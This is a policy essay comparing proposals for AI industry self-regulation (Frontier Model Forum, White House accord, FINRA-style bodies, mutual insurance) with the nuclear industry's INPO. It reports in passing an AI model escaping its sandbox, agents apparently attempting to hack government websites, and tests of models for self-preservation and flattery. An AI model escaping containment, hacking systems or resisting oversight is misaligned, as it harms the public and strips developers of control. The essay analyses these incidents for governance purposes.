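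According to Condon, lawmakers and technical experts were then pressing AI labs in general, not only OpenAI, to slow down, and the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. This looks like a mild form of shared fate. After Three Mile Island, every utility had to follow expensive new rules, whereas President Trump responded to the AI incidents by saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also bore the burden of its pauses itself, and any rivals that kept training in the meantime gained from its trouble.

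Insurance does little to give AI developers a financial stake in each other's safety. A reactor owner may have to pay for an accident at another company's plant, but Trout found in 2025 that insurers covered only small and medium-sized failures of AI products. Many developers are also start-ups that lose a lot of money, and Trout expects their managers to worry more about falling behind than about a rare catastrophe. The reactor start-ups that hesitate to join INPO are in a similar position. Shared fate is therefore weaker in AI than it was in nuclear power, although a disaster with many victims could quickly change that.

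### A few leaders and many outsiders

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the strongest American models, and close followers such as Meta and xAI bring the number of developers to about five. By Olson's reasoning, a group this small might not need to share the cost of a body like INPO. If the body cost $110 million a year and five companies benefited equally, one company would gain by paying the whole cost as long as the body was worth more than $550 million a year to the industry. With INPO's 22 members, it would have to be worth more than $2.4 billion a year.

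But a club of American companies would leave out many developers whose accidents could hurt its members. Chinese companies also train advanced models, and several release open weights, so anyone can download the model and run or alter it. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that stays out, a person who runs a downloaded model on their own machines, or someone who retrains it.

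INPO has no power over foreign reactors, and accidents in one country have hurt nuclear companies in others. But a reactor stays in one place, where its government can close it, while nobody can recall an AI model once thousands of people have copied it.

Trout raises a related problem called the unilateralist's curse. The more developers decide separately whether a model is safe to release, the more likely it is that at least one of them gets it badly wrong, even if they all mean well. As an invented example, suppose that 20 developers each have a 5 percent chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one does so is:

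1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64 percent

If five of them formed a club and cut their own risk to 1 percent each, the chance would fall only to:

1 − (0.99⁵ × 0.95¹⁵) = 0.56, or 56 percent

The example understates what the club could achieve, because it treats all 20 developers as equally dangerous. The most capable models probably carry the greatest risks, and the club's members would train most of those. How much this helps depends on how far behind the outsiders are. Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, one of the works in Hatz's review, suggests that members can't count on a long lead. Soviet spies got past the security at Los Alamos, and Ord expects leaks to keep rival AI teams close behind too.

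Governments might eventually reach some of the developers that a private industry group could not. Condon reports that Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in September to share information on AI dangers. Sharing information is much less than having Chinese and American companies inspect each other, as nuclear operators do through WANO.

### Rivals for the same customers

Unlike most utilities in 1980, AI developers can lose customers to each other, because a business can switch from one company's model to another's fairly easily. Much of a developer's advantage comes from knowing how to train models, and developers keep that knowledge secret.

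Airlines compete hard too, but they pool their safety data, which has little to do with fares and routes. In AI, safety is harder to separate from the product. Trout gives reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of safety research. In this technique, people rate a model's answers, and training steers the model toward the kind they prefer. This makes models more useful as well as better behaved, so a company that shared everything it had learned about the technique would help its rivals sell their own models.

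Trout also expects developers to spend too little on exploratory safety research, because the company that does the work pays for it up front and its rivals can copy the results. Utilities had less reason to worry about this.

Using a model of technology races that appears in Hatz's review, Stafford and colleagues found that investing in safety can increase risk by encouraging competing companies to deploy less mature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous.

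OpenAI's conduct shows how hard it is for a frontier developer to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, argued in September that no lab should keep scaling up at maximum speed. On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed for pacing AI. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover how hard it is to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

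Researchers at rival companies still work together. Apollo Research tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and its paper *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) also has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and the safety research group Redwood Research. The paper introduces a way to measure which pressures in training make unwanted traits more common. Such work helps every developer and reveals little about how any of them builds its products, so it is probably the easiest kind to share.

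### Testing a rival's models

AI developers came closest to peer inspection in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the exercise so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

Anthropic checked four OpenAI models for behavior such as flattering users, helping with harmful requests and trying to preserve themselves. OpenAI tested how two of Anthropic's Claude models handled conflicting instructions, how well they resisted attempts to talk them out of their rules, and how often they made up facts.

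The companies published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 model behaved at least as well overall as Anthropic's own models, but that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models were too willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models often declined to answer factual questions, which avoided mistakes but made the models less useful.

It is encouraging that two fierce competitors did this at all. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing. Companies can evidently keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least for a while.

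INPO's inspections go much further than the tests OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's finished products. The two companies did not examine each other's operations. Each chose its own tests, and neither received a grade or had to fix anything.

Testing only released models misses an important part of the risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods, out of regulators' sight, to speed up their own research. The model that escaped its sandbox in 2026 had not been released, so an exercise like the one in 2025 would not have covered it.

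Publishing the results may also have made OpenAI and Anthropic more polite, as happened when INPO sent its early reports to the whole industry. Anyone could read what the two companies wrote, including each other's customers.

Outside evaluators can get closer to a company's unreleased work. Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI toward "embedded" evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, assessed how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public got METR's verdict without the evidence behind it. Brinsa is a consultant writing on a personal website, but the complaint is reasonable, and people who live near nuclear plants could make much the same complaint about INPO.

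A bigger difference from INPO is that AI companies can decide which evaluators to let in. Kierans and colleagues describe safety checks as largely carried out by the companies themselves and by evaluators they hire. The nuclear industry also funds INPO, but a utility that shut out INPO's inspectors would risk losing its insurance.

Independent inspectors would make self-regulation considerably stronger. *Beyond Training* compares four ways of governing AI systems in use and rates self-regulation the weakest. Three of its 20 ratings for self-regulation are "blocked" because the mechanisms need a trusted outsider to verify what companies report. But the paper defines self-regulation as having no independent certifier, and notes that adding accredited laboratories or auditors could raise those ratings. INPO would not fit that definition because it has a separate accrediting board.

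Deeper inspection would require more trust. Hatz summarizes Ding's history of US cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing more complex technology takes close technical work, in which each side risks exposing sensitive information. AI developers face the same difficulty, and their own safety group, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), has called for clearer protections for companies that share information.

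### No agreed count of near misses

A scram means much the same thing at every nuclear plant, and operators must report it. AI developers have no equivalent. Plants must report their most urgent events to INPO within six working days, whereas OpenAI told the public in late September about things its agents had done over the summer. The basic facts of an AI incident can also be in doubt. According to Condon, the AI evaluator Transluce said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website, and OpenAI had not confirmed it.

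Hatz's review recommends defining reportable incidents in advance. Otherwise each company will decide what counts after an embarrassing incident, when it has the most reason to leave that incident out.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow AI development together. *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this left open how to measure the pace. The developers began debating how to do so in November, and on the 22nd Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before.

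Developers train a frontier model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model works through huge amounts of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, it practices tasks such as writing code, and training rewards good results. Perplexity measures the first stage. In practice, researchers use its logarithm, also called pretraining loss:

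loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. A lower loss is better. If a model gave every correct token a probability of 37 percent, its loss would be 0.99. At 45 percent, it would be 0.80. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models have losses below 0.8.

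Pachocki wants developers to set common limits based on this score and other measurements. They would promise not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor what their models do. They would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. As Stanciuc notes, Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be.

Pachocki admitted that OpenAI's published scores give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). The group of frontier developers is small enough that people notice who is holding back. thezvi calls on Anthropic by name to publish its own scores, and Anthropic did so on 4 December, 12 days after OpenAI.

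Anthropic's figures came with a reply from its chief science officer. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, praises pretraining loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, sets them out:

1. **It misses reinforcement learning.** OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.
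2. **Companies could cheat.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
3. **It could make development riskier.** If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which models practice, contributed to some recent incidents.

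The first objection is the strongest because it rests on models that already exist. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although their ability scores were 22 points apart. But Pachocki allowed for "other measurements", so Kaplan's objections count mainly against using loss alone.

Different companies' scores are also hard to compare. thezvi points out that developers split text into tokens in different ways. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 800. If the passage is split into 1,000 tokens for one model and 800 for the other, the first has an average loss of 0.8 and the second has an average of 1.0, which makes it look much weaker. Developers could correct for this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need to use the same test text. According to Cornelißen,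 OpenAI used its own internal source code, which it is unlikely to give to its rivals.

The computing power used in training is easier to compare, but a fixed limit on it will allow increasingly capable models as training becomes more efficient. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has high-impact capabilities. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with far fewer.

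Even a perfect version of Pachocki's measure would show only how capable a model is, much as a reactor's power rating shows how much electricity it can produce. INPO's inspectors need to know how well people run the plant, which a scram count helps them judge. Two developers with equally capable models could differ greatly in how carefully they contain those models.

Besides loss, Kaplan wants developers to track a model's overall ability after training, how much AI is speeding up AI research, and whether a model can evade monitoring. The last measure is closest to what an INPO inspector would look for, but it would not count incidents, and nuclear experience suggests that developers need both kinds of evidence. The corrosion at Davis-Besse caused no scrams, so a count of incidents could miss a danger that an inspector might see.

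### Will the first disaster be a mild one?

The utilities were lucky that the Three Mile Island accident was serious enough to make them act together but still left them an industry worth saving.

AI developers may not get such a warning. Kierans and colleagues describe how a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could cause widespread disruption through critical infrastructure before anyone could intervene. The damage could exceed what any industry could pay. After a disaster like that, governments would probably impose their own rules rather than wait for companies to organize.

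The incidents of 2026 could still serve as a milder warning. As far as is known, the ones on government websites did little harm, yet OpenAI stopped training because of them. The companies have also had little time to respond. In September 1979, a little over five months after Three Mile Island, the utilities had a steering committee and a draft plan for INPO. OpenAI's first pause came after the July 2026 disclosure of a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. About five months later, OpenAI and Anthropic were still debating what to measure.

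Near misses had little effect on the nuclear industry either. It failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse in 1977 and organized only after a reactor core melted. Trout argues that AI developers need not wait for their own disaster, because they can learn from what happened to the utilities. Chemical companies could have learned from the utilities too, but they started their self-regulatory program only after Bhopal.

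AI developers may also have less time than the nuclear industry had to make a new body effective. INPO gained real influence only in 1988, nine years after Three Mile Island, when Peach Bottom's executives lost their positions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports that Pachocki warned AI could accelerate its own development as soon as 2027. An AI institute that started now and grew at INPO's pace would not have similar influence until about 2035.

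## Proposals for a self-regulatory body for AI

AI developers have no equivalent of INPO. They share research and information through a club, the Frontier Model Forum, and in September 2026 six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. Google and Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory, have each proposed a stronger body like FINRA, the stockbrokers' self-regulatory organization. Thomas has worked out the most detailed design for such a body. Trout, who studied the nuclear insurers, wants developers to insure one another.

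| | Who has to join | Who inspects | What a bad result costs | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | No one by law, but the plants' insurer requires it | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Embarrassment, higher premiums, possibly the loss of insurance | The NRC, which can close a plant |
| Frontier Model Forum | No one | No one | Nothing | No one |
| White House accord | No one | Auditors that each company hires | Nothing specified | A White House task force |
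| Hassabis's plan | No one at first, later anyone releasing a frontier model in the US | The new body, before release | Eventually, no US release | A federal agency |
| Thomas's design | Every developer above a threshold, by law | The new body's own staff | Extra tests, fines or a suspended model | A federal agency that can write the rules itself |
| Trout's mutual insurer | Developers that the law requires to insure | The insurer | Higher premiums or no cover | The law that makes insurance compulsory |

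None of the AI plans makes much use of peer inspection, probably because the developers are such close rivals.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing models and managing their risks, and it helps pay for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about threats and weaknesses they discover. INPO similarly shares event reports among nuclear plants, but it also sets deadlines for reporting and sends inspectors to check whether plants have acted on the lessons.

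In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) counted every major developer except xAI as a member of the Forum in April. Thomas says the Forum lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. But INPO has no statutory authority either, and no law requires utilities to join it. The bigger differences are that the Forum does not inspect or grade its members and that a company loses little by staying out.

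Membership in the Forum has also not kept companies to their own safety practices. Thomas recounts that Anthropic, a founding member, gave up a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in acting alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that OpenAI, another founding member, cut the time it spent testing models before release.

### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The signatories include xAI, which had stayed out of the Forum, but not Microsoft or Amazon, which are members.

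Each company made four commitments:

1. It will put controls in place to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. It will give an internal team enough authority to watch for risks and deal with them.
3. It will bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board review the findings and the company's response.

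Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

The board committee is a good idea because directors may otherwise learn of safety problems too late. At Peach Bottom, INPO briefed the plant's directors only after the NRC had shut it down. AI companies may have the same problem. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored employees' security concerns months before the Hugging Face cyberattack. A board committee might have heard those concerns sooner, if someone outside management could bring them to it.

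### What has happened since

In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead it (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The charter it adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

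One of the task force's first jobs is to set up a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its rules). If companies have to report the same kinds of event in the same way, their reports could provide the count of near misses that AI still lacks. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

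In early December the companies agreed to dates for their commitments. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch for safety problems in its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
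| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards covering those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The pledges are still voluntary. The auditors have no deadline for finishing and could start a month before the company has written the standards they are supposed to check. Because these standards are internal, six companies could write six different sets and all pass.

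The accord doesn't define an independent auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that a company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or could exclude a major risk from the audit. Desai's company sells these audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is sound. By contrast, a utility cannot choose which INPO team inspects its plant or which standards the team uses.

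The accord could still grow into something more like INPO. The companies are to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* predicts that Clayton will treat this as implicit approval for a self-regulatory organization. Clayton knows that model well from chairing the SEC, which supervises FINRA. Londono (2026), at the libertarian Cato Institute, also sees the accord as a path toward self-regulation and mostly welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

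### Google, Hassabis and the Treasury

Interest in a FINRA for AI grew after the government tried to control models case by case. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials later lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas thinks neither the companies nor the government was happy with this approach.

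Google published its plan in June 2026. In Walker (2026), *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, the company's president of global affairs describes an independent organization with industry backing and federal oversight. It would set safety standards for the most advanced models and verify audits, but the audits would be voluntary, so a developer worried about failing could presumably decline one.

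On 14 July, Hassabis proposed a plan that went further. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and a new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the process had been shown to work, they would have to go through it before releasing a frontier model in the United States, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

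That would be a much stronger penalty than any INPO can impose. But a test before release comes too late for a model that a company has already used internally for months, and it might have missed the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox.

Three days after Hassabis's proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The plan would create an independent regulator for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The SEC knows how to supervise a self-regulatory body, but Thomas notes that it lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

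Hassabis wanted a body to be running by the end of the year. None of these plans appears to have become law or government policy by early December. Trump still opposed federal legislation on AI when the companies signed the accord.

### How a supervised body could work

Thomas first proposed an AI version of FINRA in April and published a fuller design in July. The April version would have turned the Frontier Model Forum into the new body, given every member a seat on its board, and charged developers fees. The July version replaced the guaranteed seats with elected ones and moved the cost from developers to the companies that supply computing power.

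**Membership.** A company would have to join if it had a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The threshold measures the scale of a model's training rather than its capabilities, as Thomas admits, so an efficient newcomer might reach the frontier without having to join. The government supervisor would eventually replace the threshold with a test of capability, and could designate companies that were plainly avoiding the rules.

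The body's technical staff would draft the rules and a federal supervisor would approve them. The supervisor could also request a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the body did not produce a good one. Companies would usually rather write a rule than have the government write it, and this pressure also helped create INPO.

The body's full-time staff would inspect a developer's choice of data, its training methods and its monitoring of models after release. Models would have to pass safety tests even if the developer planned to use them only internally, which Hassabis's plan does not require. Employees on loan from developers would help write rules but would not inspect their rivals. This would protect trade secrets, but the inspectors' knowledge would become outdated unless the body kept hiring from the industry.

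**Penalties.** Most disputes would end in a settlement that fixed the problem. The body could order more tests or closer monitoring, while the supervisor would handle suspensions and large fines. A developer could appeal to the board, then to the supervisor, and then to a federal court.

**Money and staff.** Thomas expects good AI engineers to cost about $1 million a year each. At that price, 110 engineers would cost as much as INPO's entire budget. The money would come from a charge on computing power, which suppliers would pass on to their customers, so that the body would not depend on a few developers for its income. But Google both supplies computing power and develops models, so it might still pay a large share.

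The design's closest equivalent to INPO's private meetings of chief executives is a standing committee of safety officers from every developer, with direct access to the board. Those who sign off on a model's tests might need a license, as reactor operators do. An officer who risked losing a license that other employers recognized would have a personal reason to resist pressure from a manager. But INPO put its pressure on chief executives, and safety officers seldom have a chief executive's control over budgets or release dates.

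Foreign developers are harder to regulate. They would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them, and American cloud companies could offer a foreign model only if it had passed. For open-weight models, the supervisor would keep a list of approved versions, and companies offering these models would have to attest that they had not weakened the safeguards. These measures would reach businesses fairly well but, as Thomas acknowledges, would not stop a determined person from running an unapproved model at home.

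### Making developers insure one another

Trout proposes a different way to make companies care about each other's safety. The government would require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, under rules that encourage them to form a specialist insurer, possibly a mutual owned by its customers, like NEIL. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which is a reason to be a little cautious about the enthusiasm, but the argument draws on the nuclear record.

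Suppose five developers own a mutual in equal shares, and one of them causes $10 billion of insured damage. Each of the five ends up paying $2 billion. The mutual therefore gives each developer a large financial stake in how the others behave. But the developer that caused the accident pays only a fifth of the bill, so insurance could make it more careless unless the mutual inspected its members and charged the riskier ones more. Trout would also bar a developer from insuring only with a company it owns, because nobody else would then have a stake in its safety.

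The usual objection is that insurers cannot price a disaster that has never happened. Thomas draws on cyber insurance, where the relevant data are often secret, out of date or hard to interpret. Cyber insurers took decades to make their customers noticeably safer, and did so mainly by requiring familiar precautions such as prompt software updates. Thomas concludes that insurance can eliminate the worst practices but is less suited to finding the best ones.

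An insurer can still be useful without an accurate price. The companies that insured the first American power reactors in the 1950s also had very little accident history. An AI insurer could refuse to cover a developer that did not keep its unreleased models in a secure environment, even if it could only guess at the probability that a model would escape. It could also require regular checks. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes technical tests every quarter, which suits a product that changes often.

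Thomas also argues that private insurers will not cover losses on this scale, citing the $500 million limit on nuclear liability cover. Thomas describes the next layer as government insurance, but the reactor operators provide it themselves through the Price-Anderson pool. The pool comes to about $15.8 billion, more than 30 times what the insurers will sell. If a law requires it, companies can therefore pool far more risk than outside insurers are willing to take.

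The nuclear pool spreads losses across 95 reactors, but there are only about five leading AI developers. To promise the same $15.8 billion, five developers would each have to be able to pay nearly $3.2 billion. Google could probably pay that, but an unprofitable start-up might go bankrupt and leave the others to cover its share. If several developers used the same flawed safety technique, they could also all have accidents at once. A mutual might work for accidents costing a few billion dollars, but it could not cover the catastrophes that worry people most.

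### Would the companies control it?

Critics on several sides doubt that a body dependent on AI companies would stand up to them. Wheeler argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, a Brookings Institution essay, that the aim should be to make sure AI labs make decisions in the public interest. Nguyen and colleagues compare the FINRA-style plans to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

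Thomas relies mainly on the board to prevent this. Independent governors would outnumber those from industry by two or three, and a new independent governor would need majority support from both groups. The second rule gives the companies a veto over candidates they think too strict. On a board of seven independent and five industry governors, any three industry governors could block an appointment. Thomas wants governors whom the industry respects, but the industry may be more likely to respect people who are lenient with it.

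A public majority on a self-regulatory body's board may not last, either. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) reports that FINRA has asked the SEC to let industry representatives hold a majority on its board.

Nguyen and colleagues would instead divide the work. Funders outside the industry would pay for deciding what counts as safe, AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and research institutions and civil society groups would do the testing. Companies would have to commit money and access to their models, including unreleased ones, for several years at a time, so that they could not cut off an evaluator after a bad report. This is the more convincing safeguard because it covers access as well as votes. Developers can currently decide before each release whether to let evaluators in.

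The nuclear industry funds INPO, yet INPO twice gave Peach Bottom its lowest grade, so industry funding does not always make inspectors lenient. But INPO's other members feared that an accident at Peach Bottom would hurt them too. AI developers have less to fear from each other's accidents, so a self-regulatory body for AI would probably need more outsiders on its board than INPO has.

### Small firms and antitrust

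A body dominated by the largest developers could also write rules that only they can afford to follow. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, Steele (2026) of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, worries that self-regulation could benefit a few established companies at the public's expense. Steele accepts that a self-regulatory organization could be part of AI regulation, but never all of it.

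Thomas replies that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so the cost of compliance would hardly keep anyone out. That is true only if the rules apply only to frontier models. A compliance cost of $20 million, for example, would add 1 percent to the cost of a $2 billion model but 40 percent to the cost of a $50 million one. The membership threshold therefore matters a great deal, and Thomas sensibly has the government supervisor set it, because existing members would want a threshold that favored them.

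Antitrust law is a more immediate obstacle. Competitors may generally share safety research, but an agreement to delay new products or limit their capabilities could look like a plan to restrict competition. Nuclear utilities faced little competition in 1979, whereas AI developers face a lot, and some now want to agree on a pace of development.

The accord encourages the companies to meet, and the FTC chairman's role on the task force may reassure them, since the FTC enforces competition law. Neither gives them legal immunity, so customers or rivals could still sue. Congress could exempt safety work from antitrust law, as Thomas recommends. Until it does, the president could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to sponsor a voluntary agreement that protects the companies from antitrust liability. This would be quicker than legislation, but a later president could presumably withdraw support.

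### What a company would lose by refusing

The most serious objection to the accord is that a company that breaks it faces no definite consequence. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, telling NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

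Trump has responded that companies have done "tremendous self-policing" and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA can deal with bad actors. Those agencies can investigate crimes, but hiring a weak auditor, or ignoring a good one, may not be a crime.

The government does have power over AI developers, as it showed when Anthropic had to disable Fable 5. For a developer, losing a new model could be as expensive as a long shutdown is for a utility. But the NRC works from published rules, and a plant owner can usually find out what it must fix before restarting. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had to negotiate a resolution. Such a threat may make developers eager to please the White House but leave them unsure which safety problems to fix.

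Federal agencies could also refuse to buy AI from companies that do not meet agreed standards. Thomas suggests this as a stopgap because it would not need a new law. It would put pressure on developers that sell a lot to the government, but very little on those that sell mainly to the public.
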